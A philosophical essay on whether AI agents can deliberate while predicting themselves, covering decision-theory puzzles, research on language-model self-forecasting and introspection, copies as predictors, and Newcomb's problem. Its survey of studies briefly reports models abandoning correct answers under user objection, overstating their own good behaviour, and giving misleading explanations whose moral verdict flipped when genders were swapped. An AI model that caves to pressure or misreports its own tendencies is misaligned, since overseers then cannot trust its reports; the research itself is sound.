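Nesov's rule implements a philosophical condition on deliberation in software. Kapitan's hiker presumes that none of his beliefs imply which path he will take. Slepnev's agent goes further, because the rule ensures that its formal system cannot prove that the agent won't take an option. The agent is still deterministic, but Slepnev writes that determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach", so the openness is epistemic rather than metaphysical.

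But the rule serves a different purpose from philosophers' conditions. Ginet thought that a person who knows what she will decide has nothing left to decide, and Levi argued that a person who is deliberating cannot assign credences to the acts she is choosing between. The agent in the five-and-ten problem still has to find out which note is better, and its proof about its own choice leads it to the wrong answer. It also satisfies Pereboom's efficacy condition, since its program makes it take whichever note it judges better. The problem is therefore a stronger argument for a separate openness condition than the cases of people who know what they will do.

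But the argument applies only to agents that evaluate an option by working out what follows logically from the statement that they take it. Demski and Garrabrant note that people who know they will take the ten-dollar note don't have this trouble. If they imagine taking the five, they might think "I'd have to be blind!", but they can still see that five dollars is less than ten. Demski and Garrabrant don't claim to know how to write a program that reasons this way.

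*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that the agent should reason about imaginary agents instead of itself. To evaluate the ten-dollar note, it would work out what the world program pays an agent that always takes ten. The answer is ten dollars, whatever the real agent will do. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this method evaluates each option correctly in a world like this one. He doesn't use it, because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves, and replacing one agent with a stand-in doesn't settle what its copies would do. The original five-and-ten problem has no copies, so an agent using this method could know that it will take ten and still have a correct value for five. It would not need its options to be epistemically open.

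### Agents that learn to predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build agents that use self-prediction instead of blocking it. Each agent considers many hypotheses about its *universe*, the paper's term for the agent and its surroundings together. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the agent's next action and next observation. After each action and each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it best, so it learns about its own behavior much as an onlooker would.

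The simplest of these agents chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = E[(1 − γ) × r + γ × V(h, a, e)]

Here h is the history so far, e is the next observation, r is the reward that comes with it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. V is the value of what follows if the agent behaves as it predicts it will. E is the average over the observations the agent expects after action a. A purchasing agent of this kind would judge a two-year contract partly by how well it expects to manage the deliveries. If it has been getting better at managing them, it can learn to expect further improvement.

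The agent uses self-prediction mainly to predict its *later* choices, and Levi doesn't object to that. It also has a credence about its present choice, but it doesn't favor an action for being likely. That credence matters only because the agent treats each possible action as evidence about which universe it is in, and Bayes' rule divides by that action's probability.

That probability must therefore be above zero. Meulemans and colleagues ensure this by assuming a *grain of uncertainty*: every action keeps some probability after every possible history. One hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this assumption. The agent doesn't deduce its choice from its source code, so it never reaches the certainty that led to 0/0. In effect, the assumption guarantees that every option is epistemically open.

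It doesn't guarantee that the agent will evaluate the options sensibly. Suppose an agent facing the two notes gives a weight of 0.99 to a universe where it always takes five and gets five dollars. It gives the other 0.01 to a universe where it picks a note at random, and where five pays five dollars but ten pays nothing. When it considers taking ten, it has to discard the first universe, because it never takes ten there. That leaves only the second, so it expects nothing from ten and takes five. It gets the five dollars it expected and never finds out what ten pays. This is the same failure as before, except that the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs.

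Meulemans and colleagues recognize this danger, and call a belief dogmatic if it stops an agent from making the observations that would correct it. They prove that, in some environments and with some starting weights, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can keep falling short of the policy that is best according to its own predictions. This can happen even if the agent has a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives some weight to the true universe, including itself. A grain of truth ensures that the agent's predictions become accurate, but only about what actually happens. The agent that always takes five has a grain of truth, because its first hypothesis correctly describes everything it will ever do or see.

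Giving an agent a grain of truth is also difficult, because its hypotheses must include a universe containing an agent that reasons about all those same hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle stays consistent even when a program does the opposite of whatever it answers, because it can answer such cases at random, just as a forecast of 0.5 was self-consistent for the chooser with c(p) = 1 − p. An ordinary computer can only approximate such an oracle, so the framework does not remove the limits on what a real agent can compute about itself.

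Within that ideal, an agent can know almost exactly what it will do and still choose sensibly. Suppose it has taken the ten-dollar note a thousand times, and once took the five-dollar note by accident and learned what that note was worth. The agent is now nearly certain that it will take the ten again, but it can still calculate each note's value and take the ten because it is worth more.

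## Language models asked to forecast their own behaviour

An agent that has taken the ten-dollar note a thousand times can easily forecast its next choice. Language models often face choices they have no record of making. Suppose the company asks its purchasing agent whether it would accept a low price in return for a heavy cancellation penalty, and the agent predicts that it would refuse. If it later accepts that offer from a supplier, its forecast was wrong.

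Researchers test models in much the same way. They describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, and separately put the model in that situation and record what it does. Neither run receives the other's output, so in effect one copy of the model forecasts what another will do. The forecasting copy has no choice to make, and the acting copy can't deliberately act against a forecast it hasn't received. The difficulties that MacKay and Scriven raised therefore don't arise. The experiments can show whether a model can accurately predict its choices, but not whether it could still deliberate if it had the prediction.

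### Training a model to forecast itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict small features of their own answers. For example, a model was asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and, in a separate run, to predict the second character of its answer. If it continued the list with "Togo", the correct forecast was "o". Models also had to predict whether the next number in a sequence would be even, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. They had to make these forecasts without first writing out any reasoning.

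At first, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained the models further, or fine-tuned them, on 30,000 such questions, each paired with what the model had actually done. On kinds of task left out of this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

This improvement might only reflect patterns in the examples that any capable model could learn. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 70B forecast itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, forecast Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6 percent of the time. More examples would probably not have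 closed the gap, since GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in forecasting itself.

The trained models also gave reasonable probabilities. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should forecast "a" as the second character 70 percent of the time. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behavior cut the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behavior cut the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama could not have copied the probabilities from them.

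Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model that had learned to forecast its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its responses to other prompts as well. Where its response had changed, its forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent, although nobody had trained it to forecast the new behavior. If the model had only memorized facts about itself, it would have kept forecasting its old behavior.

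Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may use *self-simulation*, in which the model internally works out that it would say "Togo" and then finds the second letter. The models' failures fit this idea. They struggled when a correct forecast seemed to require simulating a long output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also could not detect when opinions had biased their answers, and the training did not consistently make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves. An agent that forecasts without writing any reasoning has limited capacity to simulate a long deliberation.

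### What counts as privileged access

Binder and colleagues take their results as evidence of *privileged access*, a philosophical term for being able to know your own mental states in a way that other people can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your expression, your words or a medical measurement.

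In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps to cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence and then judges from it whether its temperature setting is high. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random.

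Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition includes too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, and the man wakes, reads the thermometer and says that he has a fever. His report is accurate and his fever helped to cause it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues tried the sentence task on four models, which nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

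Song and colleagues therefore require that the model's method be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They accept Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, but short answers hardly meet this requirement if the third party can run the model. An engineer with a copy of Llama could ask it for the next country and read off the second letter, which would take about as much computation as asking for a forecast and be far more reliable. The requirement makes more sense for long deliberations. If the purchasing agent could report in a few words what it would conclude after thousands of tokens of reasoning, the report would give an engineer information that would otherwise take much more computation to get.

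Comparing a model with another model raises a further problem. Llama may forecast its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o is a different kind of model. A model more like Llama might also do better than GPT-4o, by using its own responses as a guide. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, allowed for this by including nearly identical models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

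Song and colleagues gave 21 open models pairs of sentences or possible next words and measured how much more probability each model assigned to one than to the other. They then asked the models directly which sentence was grammatical or which word was the better continuation. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model. Answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but there was no extra advantage when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities. On the grammar questions, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

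This is a strong control, but it tests something slightly different from a forecast. "Which sentence is grammatical?" is a question about English, and a model might answer it correctly while tending to write something else. The models tested also had no training in reporting on themselves.

### Forecasting one's own tendencies

The most important questions about an AI agent concern its general tendencies, such as how often it gives in to a persistent supplier. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied these tendencies with nine sets of tests covering areas such as demographic bias, misuse of tools and lying under pressure. In one set, the model answers questions in many academic subjects, and the researchers measure how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model has to forecast this rate for each subject.

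Blandfort and Pawar scored the forecasts by correlation. A score of 1 would mean that the forecast rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 that they are unrelated. They tested twelve models, counting three of the largest twice, with and without reasoning. They also put the same questions in ways that didn't depend on self-knowledge:

| Information given | Model forecasting itself | Comparison |
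|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for a separate model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

When models were given only a description, their forecasts of their own behaviour had almost no predictive value. Seeing the test questions helped, but the forecasts were just as accurate when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error). The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's forecasts with every model's behaviour, the forecasts fit the model that made them only 0.02 better than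 they fit the others.

The models differed a great deal on some of the tests, so they had individual tendencies to predict. They had almost none on the test of academic ability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models forecast their own behaviour by applying a theory of how AI assistants behave. Their data showed no sign that larger models were better at picking out their own tendencies, but could not rule out a small improvement.

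The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they forecast lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would abandon a correct answer 0 percent of the time in every subject, but it did abandon some.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for untrained models. In one of its four tasks, models had to predict a specified word among the first ten of their response, and in another, which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning at length. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. But the other models had seen none of the target model's behaviour,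 and the study did not control for similarity between models, so the advantage could have arisen just because the other models differed from the target.

Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for an immediate answer to each of their ethical dilemmas, and separately for an immediate forecast of what it would choose after reasoning. The forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. This suggests that a model can sometimes anticipate the result of a deliberation without carrying it out. It doesn't show that the model is better at predicting itself than another model would be, since another model might have guessed the reasoned choices equally well.

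### Training changes the behavior being forecast

If models don't know their own tendencies, a developer could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar gave groups of similar yes-or-no questions to four models and trained them, using their own recorded answers, to say how many out of 100 such questions they would answer with "yes". The models became much better at estimating this number, but the training also changed how often they answered "yes".

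Training a model on a record of its own behavior can change that behavior, just as telling a person a forecast about them can change what they do. Let b be the model's recorded behavior and T(b) its behavior after training on that record. What the model has learned about itself is accurate only if T(b) = b. Gemma's behavior barely changed, so its new forecasts were nearly right after one round. Llama's behavior changed more, and Blandfort and Pawar say that its forecasts partly described its behavior before training. A developer could measure the new behavior and train again, much as MacKay's scientist could keep correcting her forecast, but the corrections need not converge.

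The training also had narrow effects. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B in much the same way as Binder and colleagues, its self-prediction accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its direct reports of its tendencies and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models also improved on single prompts without a comparable gain in describing their tendencies.

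Blandfort and Pawar offer a tentative explanation. When a model reads a single prompt, it already computes much of what it needs to answer, so training only has to teach it to report a feature of that answer. But how often it gives in to objections depends on its responses to thousands of prompts, and it doesn't compute all of those while answering one question. It can memorize a figure for that rate, but this won't help it predict a different tendency.

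### Explanations that help someone else forecast

Mayne, Kang and colleagues approached self-knowledge indirectly, by asking whether a model's explanations help others to predict it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its judgment. A second model then has to guess what the first will say about a similar patient, perhaps one of a different age. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

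(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An explanation that raised accuracy from 80 to 84 percent would score 0.2, because it would remove a fifth of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer to the original case. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. This small advantage appeared in all five families, including one whose models don't write out any reasoning before they answer.

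Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on which model wrote them, were so misleading that all five predicting models guessed wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

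These results are good evidence that a model's explanations contain information about how it will decide similar cases. They are weaker evidence that the model can forecast its own decisions, because another model makes the forecast. Mayne and colleagues also compared models from different families, so the advantage may come partly from differences between the models, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

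### Why the studies disagree

The studies contradict one another less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues claimed only that models *can learn* to forecast simple features of their answers, and they too found that untrained models did this poorly. In a discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of its authors says it is easy to run experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves. Binder and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who reproduced the success on single prompts but found no such advantage for general tendencies.

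Researchers disagree about whether that success shows privileged access. Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. A better test would be to train a near twin of Llama on Llama's behavior and see whether Llama still forecast itself better than the twin did. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behavior changed partly addresses this problem, because it compares how well one set of forecasts fits two closely related versions of a model. The forecasts fit the current version better, and differences between GPT-4o and Llama cannot explain that result. Binder and colleagues' evidence is therefore stronger than the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o alone.

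Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that introspection in a strong sense requires *second-order* computation as well as privileged access. In second-order computation, the model represents its own states as its states instead of just using them. They compare this to a program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. On their view, Binder and colleagues' models may have privileged access, but the models could predict their own behaviour by simulating their answers, which doesn't require second-order computation.

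This requirement is reasonable for a theory of introspection but stricter than necessary for the question about deliberators. If the purchasing agent could reliably predict that it would accept a contract, it would have the advance knowledge that Ginet thought impossible, even if it got it by simulation.

A model that simulates its answer to a business dilemma predicts its choice by working out which option to take, much as Liu and Price's guest forecasts his toast order by deciding on it. Such a forecast is more like a rehearsal of the decision than a prediction from evidence. The models that read their own past records were predicting from evidence, and a separate model did at least as well with the same records.

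### Ignorance without deliberation

Poor self-prediction is not a sign that models deliberate. A program that prints the last digit of a long calculation may have no quick way to forecast the digit, but it is not weighing anything. Many of the tasks in these experiments involve no more deliberation than that. A model that continues a list with "Togo" and fails to forecast the "o" does not know what it will do, but it has hardly made a choice. Accurate self-prediction would not show that a model does not deliberate, either, since the woman considering adoption can trust her friend's forecast and still weigh her reasons.

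Poor self-prediction doesn't guarantee that an agent's options are epistemically open. If we take Llama's reports at face value, it falsely believed that it would never give in to the user, so that option was epistemically closed to it even though it went on to give in. An agent with no opinion about what it would do might forecast equally badly, but all its options would be open.

Most of these experiments also ask for the forecast before the model has reasoned about the case, so they provide little evidence about what it could know partway through a deliberation. Before reasoning, the purchasing agent may be unable to say what it would do about a contract with a heavy penalty. Once it has written that the penalty would cost more than the low price could save, it can predict from its notes that it will refuse, and so can an engineer who reads them.

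## An AI agent forecast by its own copy

In the experiments on language models, the forecasting model had no access to the run it was forecasting. The engineer in the contract case has a better method, because she can run a copy of the agent. The copy she started at eleven has accepted the contract, while the original is still comparing the price with the penalty. What the original can know about its choice depends on what she tells it. The philosophers discussed so far did not write about this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their accounts.

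### Three versions of the contract case

If the engineer keeps the result secret, the original has the same input as the copy, so it will accept. It doesn't know this, and it would still do whichever it judged better, so nearly every account allows it to deliberate. Running the copy also didn't remove any of the original's options, because the agent's program, state and documents fixed its verdict at eleven whether or not anyone computed it early. Any threat the secret copy seems to pose to the agent's deliberation comes entirely from determinism.

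Suppose the agent learns that there is a copy, but not what the copy chose. If the engineer tells only the original, the two inputs differ and her forecast is no longer certain. To keep it certain, she must send both runs the same message, such as "two runs of you are reading these documents", and show them the same clock time. Neither run can then tell which one it is. Each can infer that the other will reach the same verdict, so its credence that the other will accept is also an act credence. Levi would say that it can't have such a credence while it deliberates. Joyce would let it grow more confident that both runs will accept as accepting looks better to it.

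In this version the agent knows that the past has ruled out one of its options, but not which one. Van Inwagen's man between the two doors similarly knows that one door is locked, but not which. However, if the agent judged it best to reject the contract, nothing like a lock would stop it, and the other run would have made the same judgment and rejected the contract too.

Finally, suppose the engineer shows the original the message "your copy accepted". The copy never saw this message, so its decision is strong evidence of what the original will do, but not a guarantee. An agent that ignores such messages will accept, and one instructed to defy forecasts will reject. The engineer can find out which kind she has by showing the message to a fresh copy. If that copy also accepts, "accept" is a self-consistent forecast, and she can give it to the original knowing that it will stay true.

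The table shows what each account implies about whether the agent can deliberate. It leaves aside Ginet's further claim that decisions have no causes.

| | Result secret | Knows there is a copy | Sees that the copy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginet | Yes | Yes | No, if it now knows what it will decide |
| Levi | Yes | Yes, but with no credence about the copy's verdict | Yes, if rejecting is still a serious possibility and it has no credence in accepting |
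| Pereboom | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is certain or treats accepting as settled |
| Hieronymi | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if it is certain |
| Van Inwagen | Yes, unless it believes that it is deterministic | Not consistently | Not consistently |

The engineer could also make the agent certain that it will accept. She writes the message "a run of you that read these documents and this message accepted" and shows it, with the documents, to a fresh copy. If that copy accepts, the message is true, and she can send it to the original. The original then has the same input as the copy, so it will accept too.

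But this message is weaker evidence about the contract than the simpler one. The copy that saw only the documents accepted because of the price and the penalty, so its decision is evidence that accepting is better. The copy that saw the new message may have accepted only because the message implied it would. Its decision is independent evidence about the contract only if it ignored the message, and in that case the original will ignore it too. An agent that understands this has good reason to compare the price and the penalty for itself, even though it is certain that it will accept. This supports Hieronymi against those who think that certainty, if not knowledge, ends deliberation.

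### Newcomb's problem with a copy as the predictor

Nobody has acted on the copy's verdict so far. If somebody does so before the original decides, the existence of the copy can affect what the original ought to choose. Newcomb's problem has this structure, because the predictor decides whether to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box before you choose between taking that box alone and taking the $1,000 as well. If R is the probability that the predictor is right, whichever you choose, the evidential values are:

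One box: 1,000,000 × R

Both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R)

Taking one box has the higher value whenever R is above 0.5005. If the predictor runs an exact copy of a deterministic chooser, R is 1, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recalls how Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem in print, strengthened the case for taking both. Nozick argued that a friend who could see into both boxes would certainly advise you to take both, so you should follow the advice you know your friend would give.

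Neal thinks philosophers overlooked the question of how the predictor can be so accurate. His August 2026 paper, *When to take one box, when to take two*, argues that a predictor could do moderately well by sorting people into groups, such as philosophy graduate students, and noting what each group usually does. Near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts. This may be impossible for human beings, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy and a small error could change the decision. But a predictor could copy a program on an ordinary digital computer exactly, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings, and get a perfect prediction.

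### Original or simulation?

A simulation that is good enough to predict you will also wonder how many boxes to take. Neal argues that you therefore cannot tell whether you are the original or the simulation, and this changes what causal decision theory recommends. If you are the original, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box for the original. With a probability of one half for each, the expected gain from taking one box is

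½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

so causal decision theory now agrees with evidential decision theory. The evidential gain is 999,000 × R, or about twice as much for an accurate predictor, because it also counts the other chooser's likely decision.

Neal's argument assumes that a simulated chooser would want the original to get the money. If it didn't, you should choose as if you were the original, and the two theories would disagree as before. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about somebody so similar to yourself. The assumption is even easier to accept for the purchasing agent, because both runs aim to save the company money and neither expects to be the one spending it.

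It also matters whether the simulation is conscious. If simulations have no experiences, you can infer from your own experiences that you are the original. The purchasing agent could hardly use this reasoning, since both runs are the same program on similar machines, and presumably either both have experiences or neither does. Neal warns that the right decision for an AI may differ from the right one for a person, because we may first have to settle whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one. But the answer may not affect the choice of boxes. If the two runs are a single chooser, its one decision determines both whether the box is filled and which boxes are taken, which further strengthens the case for taking one box.

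Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the argument to less accurate predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box, and on heads it fills the box at random. It is then right 75 percent of the time. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should count possible copies of itself, so the probability that it is the simulation could be a quarter or a third. Taking one box is better in either case, as it is whenever that probability is above 1 in 1,001. But when small changes in the agent's policy cause abrupt changes in other parties' behavior, no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities always makes causal decision theory recommend the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance.

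Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent should perhaps treat any prediction that is sure to match its action as a copy of itself, even if the predictor simulated nothing. Neal restricts the argument to simulations and recommends taking both boxes when the prediction is based on data about groups. His restriction seems right. If a supplier predicts that the purchasing agent will accept because it accepted nine of the last ten offers, the calculation doesn't involve reading the documents or comparing a price with a penalty, so the agent has no reason to suspect that it is part of the calculation.

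The version in which both runs get the same message is therefore more favorable to deliberation than it first seemed. If the agent might be the copy, the verdict in the engineer's file might be the one it is now working out, so it should not treat that verdict as beyond its influence. A run that reads "your copy accepted" knows that it is not that copy, so it can't affect the copy's verdict. It can still deliberate, because its own verdict depends on its judgment.

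### A forecast in a sealed envelope

Lloyd argued that people feel free because they cannot in general know what they will decide without going through the decision. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) objects that limits on self-prediction never stop someone else from predicting you. Alice can predict Bob's decision with only slightly more computing power than Bob needs to reach it. Aaronson thinks her forecast threatens Bob's free will more than his own would.

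MacKay emphasized that Alice may have to keep her forecast from Bob, since he might defy it. Aaronson thinks this matters little, because she can seal the forecast in an envelope for Bob to open after he has chosen. She could also send him an encrypted version, which commits her to the forecast without revealing it, and give him the key later. Aaronson thinks that if she were reliably right, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known the forecasts in advance.

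The engineer could easily do this with the purchasing agent every day. She should give the envelope to a colleague rather than send the agent an encrypted forecast, because even a meaningless string of characters would be an input that the copy didn't have. After a hundred correct forecasts, the agent would have strong evidence that somebody can compute its verdicts before it reaches them. An agent that knows it is a deterministic program should have expected this, though a person might find it shocking.

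Aaronson's objection is strongest if freedom requires unpredictability. He calls a system free in his sense only if no outsider could use any physically possible technology to predict what it will do, or even to give reliable probabilities. He considers this kind of freedom necessary for free will but not the same as it. He leaves open whether people have it, but the purchasing agent clearly doesn't.

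A sealed forecast affects deliberation much less than a known one. The agent cannot read it, so it cannot defy it, follow it or stop deliberating early because of it. From the earlier envelopes, the agent can infer that today's forecast will be right, but not whether it is "accept" or "reject", so both options are still epistemically open. The agent has essentially learned that it is deterministic, and Pereboom's conditions describe how someone can consistently deliberate while believing that.

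### Does the forecaster have to deliberate?

Another reply to Aaronson is that the engineer's forecast depended on the agent's deliberation. She got the prediction in the envelope by running the whole comparison of price and penalty on another machine. Her success does not show that the comparison is unnecessary, since she would have had no forecast without it.

Aaronson's own reasoning supports this reply. He sees no practical test that could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. In Newcomb's problem, you could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a predictor that was reliable whatever you did would need to model you in so much detail that Aaronson would count the model as another you. This reasoning led him, independently of Neal, to the same argument for taking one box.

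But many forecasters succeed without reproducing the agent's reasoning. Lloyd's wife knew what he would order because she remembered earlier lunches, and a supplier might notice that the purchasing agent always rejects penalties above half the price. The reply therefore needs an account of when a forecaster has to reproduce the reasoning.

Krumm and Müller propose the idea of *computational sourcehood*. A process has it if attempts to reproduce its results can typically succeed only by simulating the process almost exactly, step by step, however long that takes. In their story of John the cook and the computer in the safe, John would be right to worry if the computer could predict his omelette by a method unrelated to his thoughts, because those thoughts might then not be the source of the omelette. But if every successful prediction has to include a counterpart of his thoughts, then the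 process in the safe contains John too, provided we identify him with the pattern of his thinking and not with the matter in his apartment.

To make this precise, Krumm and Müller use universal machines, which can do the work of any other program. Given a description p of a program T and an input x, a universal machine U produces the result that T would:

U(p, x) = T(x)

They conjecture that U gets this result for most programs by simulating T step by step. Textbook universal machines do this by repeatedly looking up T's next instruction and carrying it out on a stored record of T's memory, so an observer can read T's state from the machine after each cycle.

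The conjecture cannot hold for every program. For example, a program might calculate an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. A universal machine U could recognize this program, skip the calculation and print nothing. Krumm and Müller therefore claim only that U has to simulate a large and varied set of programs.

It is harder to define what it means for U to contain T's steps. We need a rule for reading T's state from U's, and two examples show how such a rule can go wrong:

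- *The clock.* A machine that only counts seconds would contain every program if the rule could be any calculation at all. The rule could take the count, run T for that many steps, and report T's state. The rule would then be doing the simulating.
- *The encrypted simulation.* To prevent this, we might allow only simple rules. But a universal machine could simulate T faithfully while encrypting almost all of T's memory at every step. No simple rule could find T's state, even though the machine was computing it.

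Krumm and Müller most recently proposed that similar states of T should correspond to similar states of U. They have not found a precise definition of "similar", and the conjecture remains unproved.

The engineer's copy repeats every step of the agent's reasoning whether or not the conjecture is true. The conjecture matters for forecasters that are not copies, but we could learn little about most of them even from a proof. It concerns machines that can reproduce the results of *every* program, while a supplier only has to predict one agent's response to one kind of contract and can tolerate occasional errors. Some shortcuts may already exist, since GPT-5.2 could partly anticipate the results of its own reasoning without writing it out. It is therefore partly an empirical question how much the purchasing agent's verdicts depend on its deliberation.

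*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that requiring a lot of computation cannot make an agent the source of its actions: "An expensive determination is still a determination." An agent could be rational and respond to reasons even if a manipulator had designed how it deliberates. The purchasing agent's situation is close to this, since its developers trained it and the company wrote its instructions. Krumm and Müller can answer part of the objection, because their idea of sourcehood concerns what a prediction has to contain, not how much computation it takes. It can show that nothing bypasses the agent's comparison of price and penalty, but not that the agent is responsible for caring about prices and penalties as it does, which is what the objection demands.

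### Is the openness only a lack of knowledge?

While the result is secret, rejecting the contract is epistemically open to the agent but not to the engineer. One response is that the option is open only in this epistemic sense, which is not enough for freedom. Van Inwagen would say this of a deterministic agent. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) takes the same view. It defines free will as the ability to violate physics, so no animal or machine has it.

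They nevertheless argue that a robot in a deterministic world can "rightly and firmly" believe in its own free will. Their robot has many processors that compete to put a short message on a small shared stage. The winning message is broadcast to all the processors at once and counts as the robot's conscious thought. When the robot has to choose a move in a game such as chess, it broadcasts questions like "if I do this, then what?" and settles on the move that seems best. Physics has already determined the move, but the robot has to compute to find out what it is, which takes time. Meanwhile, it knows that it will choose whichever option it decides is best.

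The claim that a robot without free will can rightly believe it has free will is best interpreted as meaning that the robot rightly believes something weaker, namely that its decision will follow from its judgment. Taken literally, the claim seems contradictory. The weaker belief is nearly the same as Pereboom's efficacy condition. On this interpretation, Blum and Blum's robot also illustrates a more favorable response, that the openness is only epistemic but deliberation needs nothing more. Pereboom, Caruso and Kapitan all take this view, so they can accept that rejecting the contract was never metaphysically open and still hold that the agent deliberates rationally.

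Lloyd attributes the feeling of freedom to the unpredictability of one's own decisions, but Blum and Blum attribute it to recognizing that one has options and must keep computing to choose between them. In the version where the agent sees the copy's verdict, it can predict its decision quite well. If Lloyd is right, any sense of freedom the agent has should then fade, but if Blum and Blum are right, that feeling should last as long as the agent still has to work out which option is better. Blum and Blum's explanation also fits the people in Hieronymi's examples better, since the woman who trusts her friend's prediction still regards adopting a child as something for her to decide.

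List instead denies that the openness is only a lack of knowledge. On his view, the agent's options are real at the level at which we describe it as an agent, because its goals and beliefs leave both possible even though its exact micro-state doesn't. He gives three conditions for free will:

- *Intentional agency:* the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities:* it has different courses of action to choose from.
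- *Causal control:* its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List argues that when we explain something as an agent's act, we assume that the agent had options. When the company asks why the agent accepted the contract, it usually wants to know why the agent accepted *rather than rejected* it, and the answer has to treat rejecting as something the agent could have done.

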